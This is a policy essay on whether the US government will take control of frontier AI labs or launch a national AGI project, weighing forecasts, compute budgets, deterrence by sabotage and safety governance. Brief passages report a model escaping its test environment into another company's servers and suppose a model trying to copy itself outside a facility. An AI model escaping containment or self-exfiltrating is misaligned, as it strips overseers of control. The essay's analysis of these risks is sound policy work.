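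Governments could accept this because they kept only the last stages of production secret. An enemy with plenty of electricity still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the state controlled nearly everything from the ore onwards. If AGI turns out to be an input that thousands of organisations combine with their own data and tools, the Pentagon can buy the input on the open market and guard only what it adds. AI in 2024 fitted this pattern. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of problems in a test of real software repairs, but 14% to 23% when it ran inside Devin, a software agent that another company had built around it.

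There are two good replies to the comparison with electricity. First, a power station can't be copied onto a disk, but a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Second, it now takes less additional work before a general model can carry out a harmful act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model it was developing had got out of its test environment and into another company's servers. The model did this without any military data or secret add-ons. According to the July column, AI users also don't have to wait for power lines and motors, as users of electricity did.

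These replies are strong for hacking, where the model itself does most of the damage, but weaker for areas like submarine warfare, which depends on recordings and equipment that only navies have. Electricity is still a counterexample to the general rule that states take over any technology that decides wars, so Aschenbrenner needs the narrower claim that AGI will already be dangerous when it leaves the lab.

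Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China's government within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) went further and said that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. Outsiders can hardly check either claim, because successful spies keep quiet and their victims may never find out.

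Even if both are true, the government could respond by vetting employees and guarding buildings, as it does at the private companies that make its bombers, without merging any labs. Theft also weakens the case for a lockdown in one respect, since there is less to protect once China has the methods. According to the July column, large American companies already run Chinese "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. The best counterargument is that a lockdown protects the next model, which is worth far more than the last if progress is fast.

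The forecast about Washington's attention has held up fairly well. The executive branch has been reviewing unreleased models since June 2026 under an order that, according to Buntz, requests voluntary submission up to 30 days before release. But government attention does not necessarily lead to a takeover. Covid supports Aschenbrenner's prediction of a sudden response better than his prediction of a merged national lab. Congress spent trillions in 2020, but the government did not nationalize a vaccine maker. It ordered doses in advance and used the Defense Production Act to give manufacturers priority for supplies.

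Officials can also take AI very seriously and conclude that interference would help China. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order, which included a 90-day review, a few hours before the ceremony. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist David Sacks had called to say that it would slow American labs down. The industry would probably fight hard against a merger too, and its success in stopping the review suggests it has the influence to do so.

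The remaining premise, an analogy to nuclear weapons, is the most intuitive. DT Next's *Why Are We at the Mercy of the World's Weirdest Men?* asked readers in late 2026 to imagine the start of the Cold War with the chief executives of Lockheed and Boeing in control of the nuclear arsenal. Few people would defend that arrangement, but American control of weapons usually stops short of state ownership. Lockheed's shareholders own the company that builds fighter jets, and the government decides who may buy the jets. The state insists on controlling how weapons are used but leaves much of the manufacturing to private owners.

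AI strains that arrangement because the same model can write advertisements and find security holes in a bank's software. Few people object when the government forbids the sale of fighter jets to the public. But a ban on selling Larkspur's best model would eliminate most of the company's income, so someone else would have to pay for the research. The alternative is to let Larkspur sell a weakened version and keep the full one for approved users, which resembles the split predicted in the July column.

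A president who wanted to own the frontier labs would probably need authority from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Woodrow Wilson did have a statute behind him when he took over the railways, which the government ran from the end of 1917 until 1920. Congress might authorise a takeover of the labs after a disaster, and much of the argument for inevitability depends on one happening.

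### Control by small steps

The strongest rival forecast is that the government will gain control of frontier AI, but probably without ever creating a Project. The argument rests mainly on the cost and difficulty of nationalizing the labs. Google DeepMind's work runs through Google's other products, so the state could not easily separate out the lab, and buying the parent company would cost trillions. Many officials also believe that competition keeps America ahead. On this view, nearly all their worries about AI have remedies less expensive and disruptive than ownership, so they will try those first and leave full nationalization as a last resort.

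The government might gain control of a hypothetical AI company, Larkspur, through a series of separate crises. After a foreign agent is found on its staff, the government requires security clearances and stations inspectors in the building, as it does at nuclear power plants. A customer uses Larkspur's model to rob a bank, and a new rule requires the company to verify its customers' identities. Testers find that its next model can design a pathogen, so Larkspur must get a permit before it trains anything larger. Then it runs short of money, and the government rescues it in return for control of the board, as happened with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Nobody has decided to nationalize Larkspur, but officials now have a say in whom it hires, what it trains and who may buy the result. Buying the remaining shares would give the government the profits but little additional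 control.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks nationalization is already under way. He considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies, but counts equity stakes, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes as the beginnings of nationalization. He cites India, where the government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a company it has supported with public money and computing power. He also suggests that companies might go along with nationalization because people distrust them and a modest public shareholding could give them some legitimacy.

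Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that regulation might suit a slow transition, but that once AI systems were improving themselves, the situation would change every week. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether to delay a training run by three months for safety while China caught up. A government that adds one rule after each incident could not keep up. If he is right about the speed, the government might move in small steps for years and then take over when the crisis comes.

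The steps may also never give the government control. An inspector, a procurement officer and an export official may work for different departments and want different things from Larkspur, and together they might cause long delays without anyone directing the research. Governments also sometimes give up powers. The US government sold its last shares in General Motors in 2013, four years after rescuing the company, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records that export controls had loosened by May 2026, although Aschenbrenner had wanted them tighter.

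Even so, small steps seem more likely than hard nationalization over the next few years, because they do not require any single decision that companies and their allies could unite to stop. That judgement would have to change if an AI disaster came before the small steps had a chance to work, or if officials tried them and found a lab could ignore them.

### How to tell who is right

According to the scorecard, by May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to set up a national project. Two months later, Kalash wrote that the nationalization of AI had begun. The two accounts hardly disagree about the facts and differ mainly over what to call them. Aschenbrenner's forecast has the same problem, because if an arrangement like Boeing's counts as The Project, a few large defence contracts could be enough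 to declare him right. The forecasts are worth testing only against events that people would recognise whatever terms they use.

| Forecast | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A national project by the end of 2028 | Rival labs pool their leading researchers in a secure programme whose director answers to the government, and Congress pays for most of its computing | AGI exists, and private companies still hold the weights, choose what to train next and sell the best model to the public |
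| Seizure after a backlash | Members of both parties vote to take over a lab, and give job losses or its refusal to serve the military as the reason | Jobs disappear and labs defy the Pentagon, but Congress responds only with taxes, benefits or a change of supplier |
| Control by small steps | Binding powers over hiring, training and release accumulate across several years and more than one president | Officials drop the powers after each scare passes, or take over a lab outright without having tried them |

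Several events that make headlines, such as the government taking a non-voting minority stake in a company, should count as only weak evidence of a takeover. Voluntary testing shows officials are interested, but a lab can withdraw from it. A threat against one company is stronger evidence if the government carries it out, and stronger still if the courts allow it.

Aschenbrenner's forecast also depends on AGI arriving roughly when he predicted. If there is neither AGI nor a government project by the end of 2028, his dates will have been wrong, but that won't test his claim that a government that sees AGI coming will not leave it to a private company.

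## Would a single government project reach AGI sooner or more safely?

A crash programme can speed up only work that people already know how to divide. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that if the American government had spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody had broken the problem into parts such as enrichment and metallurgy. By 1942 physicists had a list of parts, and the Army could put a team to work on each.

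Levin and Maas call that later stage a "runway", when the main theory exists and a huge injection of money could produce AGI within several years. They also consider that there might be no runway, because a single cheap insight could suddenly turn existing systems into AGI. In that case, there would be nothing useful to spend a national project's money on.

### Is the remaining work mostly engineering?

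In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI lab had secured funding of even a few billion dollars a year. Five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion, and Levin and Maas reasoned that one of them would have funded a lab that could make a convincing case that AGI was close.

Labs now have far more money than that. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a single day in November 2026. Its investors may be paying for a profitable coding assistant, whether or not it leads to AGI, so the investment is a less clear signal than it looks. But by Levin and Maas's test, the field has moved a long way towards the runway.

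They suggested other signs as well. Researchers should be able to predict what more computing power will achieve, and progress should depend more on equipment than on rare talent. It also helps if teams can try several approaches at once and quickly find out when one has failed. AI meets the equipment condition well and the speed condition fairly well, since a team can test a small model within days even if a large one takes months to train.

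The predictability of AI progress is harder to judge. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, capabilities have increased "steadily and predictably" as developers used more computing and data. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, replies in effect that nobody understands this relationship well and that new abilities can surprise a model's own developers. Both can be right, because developers can forecast a model's average error much better than whether it will be able to run a laboratory.

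The plainly missing sign is an agreed list of remaining problems that, once solved, would add up to AGI. Specialists can hardly write one while they disagree about what AGI is. The government has misjudged the field's readiness before. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on a programme that Levin and Maas describe as an early attempt at AGI, but the science was far too immature.

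The condition is about half met, because more money will almost certainly buy better models, but nobody knows whether it will buy AGI. That uncertainty may not prevent a race. Levin and Maas warn that once a government thinks it can sprint to AGI, it will assume its rival can too, and may start before it is sure that either can.

### What would the government add?

The original Manhattan Project looks small beside the AI industry. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds up the four companies' planned capital spending as of their first-quarter results. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026), and Google's parent company has raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps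 up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026).

Spending as a share of GDP is a better guide to a country's effort on a project than the amount spent. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives peak-year spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as shares of GDP. Its Apollo-era figure includes all NASA spending, which may be why other writers give a share half as large.

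| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| The whole Manhattan Project | About $28 billion in 2025 dollars |
| One year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP (0.4%) | $122 billion |
| One year at NASA's peak share of GDP (0.8%) | $244 billion |
| Capital spending planned by four companies for 2026 | About $725 billion, since raised |

At that rate, the four companies spend the cost of the Manhattan Project about every two weeks. Some of the money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and many of the chips will run models for customers rather than train new ones. But even half of a year's spending would exceed NASA's largest annual budget.

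Levin and Maas defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which they thought would put it beyond the private sector's reach. Ten times the four companies' spending would be over $7 trillion a year, almost a quarter of the American economy, and no government will spend that much in peacetime. Anthropic alone was spending on computing at a rate of about $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Ten times that is $180 billion, which falls between the figures for the two peak years in the table. Congress could therefore outspend any one lab by that margin, but not the whole industry.

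Berg and Ho, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated that a national project with such a budget could carry out a training run of up to 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, and 500 times as many as the largest run when they wrote.

They based that figure on two estimates, one lower and one higher. In the first, the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, and each dollar buys 30% more computing every year. The project then runs all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, using a less precise form of arithmetic that doubles the rate, and performs about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second estimate projects Nvidia's sales forward, which gives the United States the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023, and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

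Running those chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho did not think this would stop the project. American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first.

The estimate assumes ample money and political support, no conflict over Taiwan, and no jump in chip prices when the government starts buying. It also assumed a start in 2025. No national project has begun, so the end of 2027 is no longer realistic on those terms. Private spending has also overtaken the budget that Berg and Ho imagined. A smaller result, given in a footnote, holds up better. If the government put existing chips under one organisation without buying more, the largest project would have four to five times as much computing power as before,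 which Berg and Ho think would bring progress forward by about a year.

The calculation leaves out a cost of pooling. Many of those chips serve paying customers, and a company that hands them over for 100 days loses income it would have used to buy more. Larger training runs also need smaller trial runs first to find out what breaks, and more money does little to speed up that process. Berg and Ho suggest this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

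A government can offer more than chips. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes that the Army speed up contracting and send Reserve and National Guard units to help build data centres and power plants for short periods. Oak Ridge, where the wartime project enriched uranium, is one of the sites the Department of Energy is considering. The Army could also guard the sites with mixed teams of counterintelligence agents, data scientists and network defenders.

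Unlike a company, the government can use legal compulsion. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might use the Defense Production Act to give the project so many chips that AI companies, though still privately owned, could no longer train frontier models. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

A single project could therefore plausibly be faster, perhaps gaining a year from pooling resources and some months more from faster construction. But it would lose time merging rival companies and getting security clearances for their staff. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that a large fraction of the researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, so a project that admitted only people with clearances would exclude many of the researchers it was meant to bring together.

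### Would rivals let it finish?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, made the main strategic case against a national project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They object that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes other powers will do nothing to stop it.

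If Washington pooled the labs at a desert site and announced that it would build superintelligence before anyone else, officials in Beijing could feel threatened even if they didn't think the United States was hostile. They might believe that a country with sole possession of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including a way to disable China's nuclear forces. An American promise not to do so would do little to reassure them, since nobody could enforce it afterwards. The site would be too big and too hot to hide easily underground, so China could watch it grow. Because China could damage the project while it was unfinished, waiting would be more dangerous for China than sabotage.

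In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney ranks possible attacks by severity, from cyberattacks on training runs to cutting cables and assassinating researchers, then missile strikes, and finally nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would burn out electronics across the country. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists in rough form, because no great power could safely let another reach superintelligence alone. They want governments to make it more orderly by explaining which steps would provoke sabotage and by letting each other inspect data centres. Above all, they want to deter states from letting AI systems take over AI research completely and improve themselves without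 human help.

Several researchers doubt that the stand-off would work. Delaney splits the prediction into three parts and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier parts hold: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States got there alone (70%), it would then mount attacks serious enough to delay the American project by at least six months (60%), and Washington would back down (60%). The probability of all three is about 25%. These figures are one person's judgement, but even on a sympathetic estimate, sabotage probably would not stop a national project. Still, few governments would start a programme of this size if they faced a one-in-four chance of such a confrontation with a nuclear power.

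The doubt about China's fear matters more than the exact odds. Delaney notes that even an early superintelligence might fail to find and disable every nuclear missile, and that a few dozen surviving missiles would be enough to deter an attack. If so, China has less reason to risk a war over an American data centre, but the United States would also gain much less by winning the race. Supporters of the project who make this argument give up a good part of their case for racing.

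A second dispute concerns red lines. Nuclear deterrence rests on an event nobody can mistake. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that AI offers nothing so clear, since a lab can add chips and automate its research a little at a time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* reaches a similar verdict by comparing the proposal with the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated trigger. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about superintelligence for many years.)

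Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that vague threats often work. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. This is a fair answer to the demand for precision, but it is less reassuring about mistakes. A country that does not know where the line is may cross it by accident, and an AI project gives it many chances to do so. Political scientists at the RAND Corporation also raised this objection and pointed to attacks launched on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but argue that the race itself would create it with or without their proposal.

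Defenders of a national project could reply that it should protect itself. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, recommends something close to that. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators who toured data centres with them, and concluded that the project would need a new data centre with security built in. Existing ones contain Chinese components that could carry hidden devices for spying or sabotage. Moving the supply chains for these components to America would take years.

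Stronger security may make the stand-off more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, a missile strike would be the only threat left. Delaney therefore lists a possible policy for those who prefer deterrence to racing: the United States should refrain from the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what it is doing and need not bomb it to slow it down. The Harrises want to lock China out, but deterrence by mutual sabotage requires letting China see what the United States is doing. Those running a national project would have to choose between these approaches by judging whether a stolen model or a frightened rival is worse.

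The Harrises also want the project to disrupt similar work by adversaries. Chinese officials would then see an American programme racing for superintelligence, hiding its progress and attacking China's own programme. Few designs seem more likely to provoke the reaction that Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

Most of this applies to private labs as well. If OpenAI were about to build superintelligence, China would have the same reason to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja say the tension comes from the technology, not their proposal. A government project would still make matters somewhat worse, because it would reveal a national purpose that Beijing might otherwise only suspect and gather the targets in one place.

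The United States could also prepare to come second for a while. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes avoiding an all-out race and making America's AI industry resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower made sure it could survive a first strike and so had less reason to strike early. The strategy is attractive if an early lead in AGI turns out to be temporary, but resilience would not help if the leader could make its advantage permanent.

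### One project or several?

The main safety argument for a single project is that it would be freer to stop. A lab that finds something alarming in a new model has to consider that a domestic competitor may release a similar one next month. A merged project would have no domestic competitors, so its director could spend three more months on testing without losing ground domestically.

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists about how to design such a project, but took no position on whether anyone should build it. She recommends that Congress empower a board of technical experts to forbid new training runs. Before each stage, the staff would have to make the case that going ahead was safe. Junior researchers as well as leaders could call an emergency halt, and anyone with a safety concern could stay anonymous while a representative argued it for them. A separate team would estimate the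 risk of catastrophe at every checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk would not also be the ones assessing it.

She takes one precedent from the intelligence agencies. In 1959 they created CRITIC, a system for urgent warnings, and within a year it cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Through a similar channel, the president could learn that an AI model had tried to copy itself outside the facility. Private labs don't have to report to anyone that quickly.

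These arrangements are sensible and go well beyond anything the 2024 commission recommended. Their weakness is that foreign competition remains. The public reason for the project would be to beat China, and a director who paused it would have to explain why to a president who had promised to win. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes this and asks leaders to keep open the option of abandoning the race. That might be possible if they agreed on the conditions before starting, but they seem much less likely to agree on them for the first time once the race is under way.

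Speed also makes safety testing harder. At the time she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever effective computing doubled, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. (Effective computing counts better methods as well as more chips.) The 500-fold jump that Berg and Ho describe contains about nine doublings, before counting any improvement in methods. Training a model at each doubling and testing it properly would use up much of the time the project had gained. Going straight to the largest run would leave staff facing nine doublings' worth of new abilities at once, in a system that she thinks could already be dangerous during training.

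Security is a better argument for centralization. Guarding one site and vetting one workforce is easier than doing the same at half a dozen companies whose executives are judged on how fast they release products. A former OpenAI researcher quoted in *America's Superintelligence Project* guessed that the company knew its security was poor but considered falling behind in the race worse than a minor penalty. A government that owned the project could weigh security and speed differently.

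But putting all the work in one project would also make it more vulnerable to spies and saboteurs. The intelligence professionals whom the Harrises interviewed described how a private lab might lose its lead. The lab gets close to superintelligence, Chinese spies notice and copy what they need, saboteurs quietly break the lab's next training runs, and Chinese companies finish the work. If there were several American labs, at least one might escape this, whereas a well-placed spy in a single national project could steal everything and an undetected saboteur could stop all the work.

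Competition also protects against technical mistakes. If Larkspur chooses the wrong method, a rival may have chosen the right one. The wartime Army solved this by paying for several ways to enrich uranium. A modern director could do the same, but would have to keep funding approaches that seemed to be failing while under pressure to finish. Private investors are also bad at this, since they tend to crowd into whatever worked last. Merging the labs would therefore weaken this protection, though perhaps by less than it first appears.

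The hardest problem is the concentration of power. The Harrises, who favour deep government involvement, say that superintelligence would concentrate power in ways that existing checks and balances weren't designed to handle. They want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked, and an "offramp" that would eventually give its benefits to ordinary Americans. Nobody has yet worked out how to protect either arrangement from a president who wanted to keep the system for himself.

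MIRI considers even a well-run project unwise. Its researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat a US national project as one of four paths the world might take, and they prefer an internationally agreed halt. Their main reason, like Tegmark's, is that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, whoever owns it. Their disagreement with the Harrises is about how much time is left. A secure American project may be the least bad choice if rivals are going to build superintelligence soon whatever America does, but if a halt is still possible, the project would probably prevent it.

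### Apollo or Manhattan?

A programme could also be national without being secret or military. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, take the Apollo moon programme as their model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so neither is a natural opponent of large federal projects. They agree that American leadership in AGI is vital, but think that leading requires using AI everywhere as well as inventing it first.

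Their programme would teach people to use AI and set up local offices, like those that once brought new methods to American farmers, to help small businesses adopt it. It would fund the use of AI in schools and hospitals, as well as research that companies neglect, including work on safety and on alternatives to today's models. It would also build a national store of data, expand the electricity supply, especially from nuclear power, and conduct diplomacy with China to keep the competition from becoming military.

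They oppose secrecy partly because they expect a classified AGI project to turn the public against AI. By their count, nuclear power has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet the public turned against it, partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also doubt that America would beat China in a race to build very large projects. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

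Apollo was more like the Manhattan Project than the comparison suggests. NASA was also a central agency pursuing one dramatic goal, and it did so to beat the Soviet Union, so a programme modelled on it would hardly look peaceful to a rival merely because it was public. Chessen and Martell describe something closer to a broad policy for education, energy and research. It might well do more for the country than a secret project, but it would probably not reach AGI sooner. It would also need some secrecy, since they too want the most expensive models protected from theft.

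Their view of AGI as a tool with countless uses also affects how much finishing first is worth. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even the crudest bomb changes how others treat it. AI's value, by contrast, rises by degrees, and the best language model of 2023 would not be impressive today. If that remains true, a project that arrived first and then stopped would soon lose most of its advantage. That would change if AI systems began to improve themselves so fast that nobody could catch up, which is the possibility that people who want a race have in mind.

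Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds one useful. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, which polls suggest most Americans dislike, while some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. The heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. A national project would move those decisions from a chief executive to the White House. This would answer the complaint that nobody elected Sam Altman, but one person would still make the decisions unless Congress required a second person's approval.

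In her account, the comparison fails once a model is released. A nuclear weapon does harm when a leader decides to use it, but most of the harm from a model comes after release, when some of the people with access use it to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. No government has ever given the public nuclear weapons. A national project that kept its model from the public would avoid this problem but give up most of the economic benefit. If it sold the model, as Aschenbrenner expects once the danger has passed, officials would face the same decision companies face now about who may use it and for what.

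## Which conservatives welcomed a national project, and why?

The conservatives who called for a Manhattan Project in AI were mostly national-security hawks and members of the tech right with an interest in defence. Most of them also wanted less regulation. The two positions are compatible, because a government can fund a national project while placing fewer restrictions on companies. But an AGI programme on the scale of the wartime project could also put officials in charge of an industry, and supporters cited defence to justify this departure from their usual trust in markets.

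### The defence exception

Free-market thinkers have made an exception for defence since Adam Smith. He supported the Navigation Acts, which kept foreign ships out of much of Britain's trade, even though he thought they held back the country's wealth. The argument for treating AGI the same way has four steps.

1. Companies competing for customers usually decide better than officials what to build.
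2. They do not supply enough national defence, because a company that helps to deter an enemy cannot charge everyone it protects.
3. AGI is near, and the country that gets it first will decide the balance of power.
4. The government should therefore make sure that America gets AGI first.

Supporters point to different market failures. Benson Pham led a university chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign-policy group. He argues in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* that no firm counts deterring adversaries when calculating its return on an investment. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, worries more about spies. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), he writes that Silicon Valley has no background in counterespionage and will need Washington's help.

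The third step turns an ordinary technology into a defence matter, and it is the hardest to establish. The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo to the incoming president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), named two Beijing research institutes that openly aim to build AGI. This is more direct evidence of Chinese intentions than the commission had offered two months earlier, but it does not show that AGI is near or that the first country to build it would stay ahead.

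Someone can accept all four steps without supporting state control, because the конclusion is only that the government should make sure America gets AGI, not that it should build it. The right remedy depends on what is holding the companies back. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical lab, has the money and the researchers but must wait seven years to connect a data centre to the grid, which Pham says is the longest wait in some areas. A faster permit would solve the problem and leave Larkspur's owners in charge. Likewise, foreign spying justifies better security but not a change of ownership. The argument supports state control only if Larkspur could build AGI but refused to supply it on terms the government could accept, or if officials thought no company should have it at all.

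The exception is also hard to limit. Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional that the DX rating the commission wanted would not let the government seize anything. But he thought giving it first claim on every AI chip, every industrial transformer and every lab's model would come close to "command-and-control powers" over whatever the project needed. Hospitals, banks and film studios also want AI chips, so these rules would affect much more of the ordinary economy than special rules for fighter jets do.

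### The 2024 draft order

Before the commission reported, Trump's allies combined deregulation and military spending in one draft executive order. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) describes the draft, which had a section called "Make America First in AI". It called for a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". "Industry-led" agencies would evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

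The draft responded to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used emergency powers to require safety testing for the next generation of models. Trump's allies wanted the government to impose fewer requirements on AI companies and buy more from them. Companies such as Palantir and Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, could expect to gain from both changes, and the Post noted that executives at such firms had supported Trump.

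It is unclear how many people supported the document. A source told the Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank run by former Trump officials, were involved. AFPI said that the draft was not its official position and was one of thousands of ideas it received each month. Trump's campaign said that only announcements from Trump or his authorised staff counted as policy.

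The Post's account of the draft describes multiple military "Manhattan Projects" and does not mention AGI. A drone that picks its own targets fits the wartime model much better than AGI does, because it has one main buyer and a test that everyone can understand. A conservative could support such projects without thinking that machines will soon match people at every kind of mental work.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but the one he signed three days later contained no Manhattan Projects. AFPI's later priorities were closer to the deregulatory half of the draft. In December 2025, *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework* (Mahmood 2025) praised an order against state AI laws and called on Congress to set a national framework.

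The Heritage Foundation, the best-known conservative think tank in Washington, was also working on AI while the draft order was being written. According to the Post, its Project 2025 plan for a second Trump term included policies to encourage AI research in America and limit China's access to the technology. Those aims reflect the same rivalry with China, but neither requires a national project.

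### Chris Wright's "second Manhattan project"

Chris Wright, a former oil and gas executive, had been energy secretary for three weeks when he visited Los Alamos in February 2025. Laskey reports in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’* that Wright told reporters outside Oppenheimer's old house that "AI is the next Manhattan Project" and that it would be "equally harrowing" to come second. He said AI's importance for defence, economics and science was hard to overstate.

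He repeated the comparison four days later at Oak Ridge, where he called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. The policy he announced there was about electricity. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* reports that his department would promote nuclear energy at the site, mainly to power AI. Wright also put energy first in his statement in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), saying that America would win the AI race, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance".

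Also at Oak Ridge that day, more than 1,000 scientists from nine national laboratories spent the day testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, stood beside Wright. The government was trying out products that companies already sold, whereas in the wartime project it had ordered one that did not yet exist.

Wright wrote on X in July 2025, again using the phrase, that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. The same day, Trump announced $92 billion of private investment in data centres and energy. The government's part in this Manhattan Project was to help companies find power and land, and then to use what they made. These remarks included no proposal for officials to own a model or direct a lab.

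The comparison also suited Wright's job, since his department runs the laboratories that grew out of the original project and he would naturally say that the next great race will depend on them. The politicians who toured Oak Ridge with him had local reasons to agree. Senator Bill Hagerty said that the race required computing power and energy, and that "Tennessee has both". Chuck Fleischmann, whose district includes Oak Ridge, chairs the House subcommittee that oversees the department's budget. Legislators who would dislike federal control of OpenAI can easily support money for a federal laboratory in their own state or district.

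Readers could still have concluded that Wright, the energy secretary, had endorsed the commission's more drastic programme, when his policy was to build more power stations. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (March 2025) mentioned his phrase directly after the commission's proposal.

### Two plans for a partnership

Pham and Laye both reject a state-run project and want the government to work with private labs. Pham wrote after the launch of the Genesis Mission, the federal AI-for-science programme, which he considers too closely tied to government laboratories. He wants to add a National AGI Consortium, with private companies holding most of the board seats. Companies and the government would both fund it, but the government would release its share only as the consortium met its targets.

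Pham's main model is SEMATECH, a group that 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987 because Japanese companies were gaining market share. The companies and the Pentagon each paid half of its $200 million annual budget, and the companies set the research agenda. SEMATECH could not sell chips, so its members kept competing with each other. In 1994 its board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996. Pham credits SEMATECH with restoring America's lead in semiconductors. Others dispute how much of the recovery it caused, since Japan's economy also slumped in those years.

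Pham applies the ban on products to AI as well, so the consortium could not develop AGI products of its own. It would arrange power and computing, manage competitive purchasing, and pay for research that no company would fund alone, such as work on testing models or understanding how they work. His "national project" would therefore leave companies to build AGI, which is far from what the commission's wording suggests.

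Pham answers three objections from the right. Libertarians say that officials don't know enough to pick winners. He replies that the government would only clear obstacles and guarantee demand, and companies would still compete to build the best system. Other conservatives accept the rivalry with China but expect the government to waste the money, as they think it did with the 2022 law that subsidised chip factories. Pham agrees about the waste and proposes audits and a vote in Congress every five years on whether to continue. He takes most seriously the objection that companies will lobby to turn the programme to their own benefit. He again proposes competition for contracts, along with oversight by the Pentagon.

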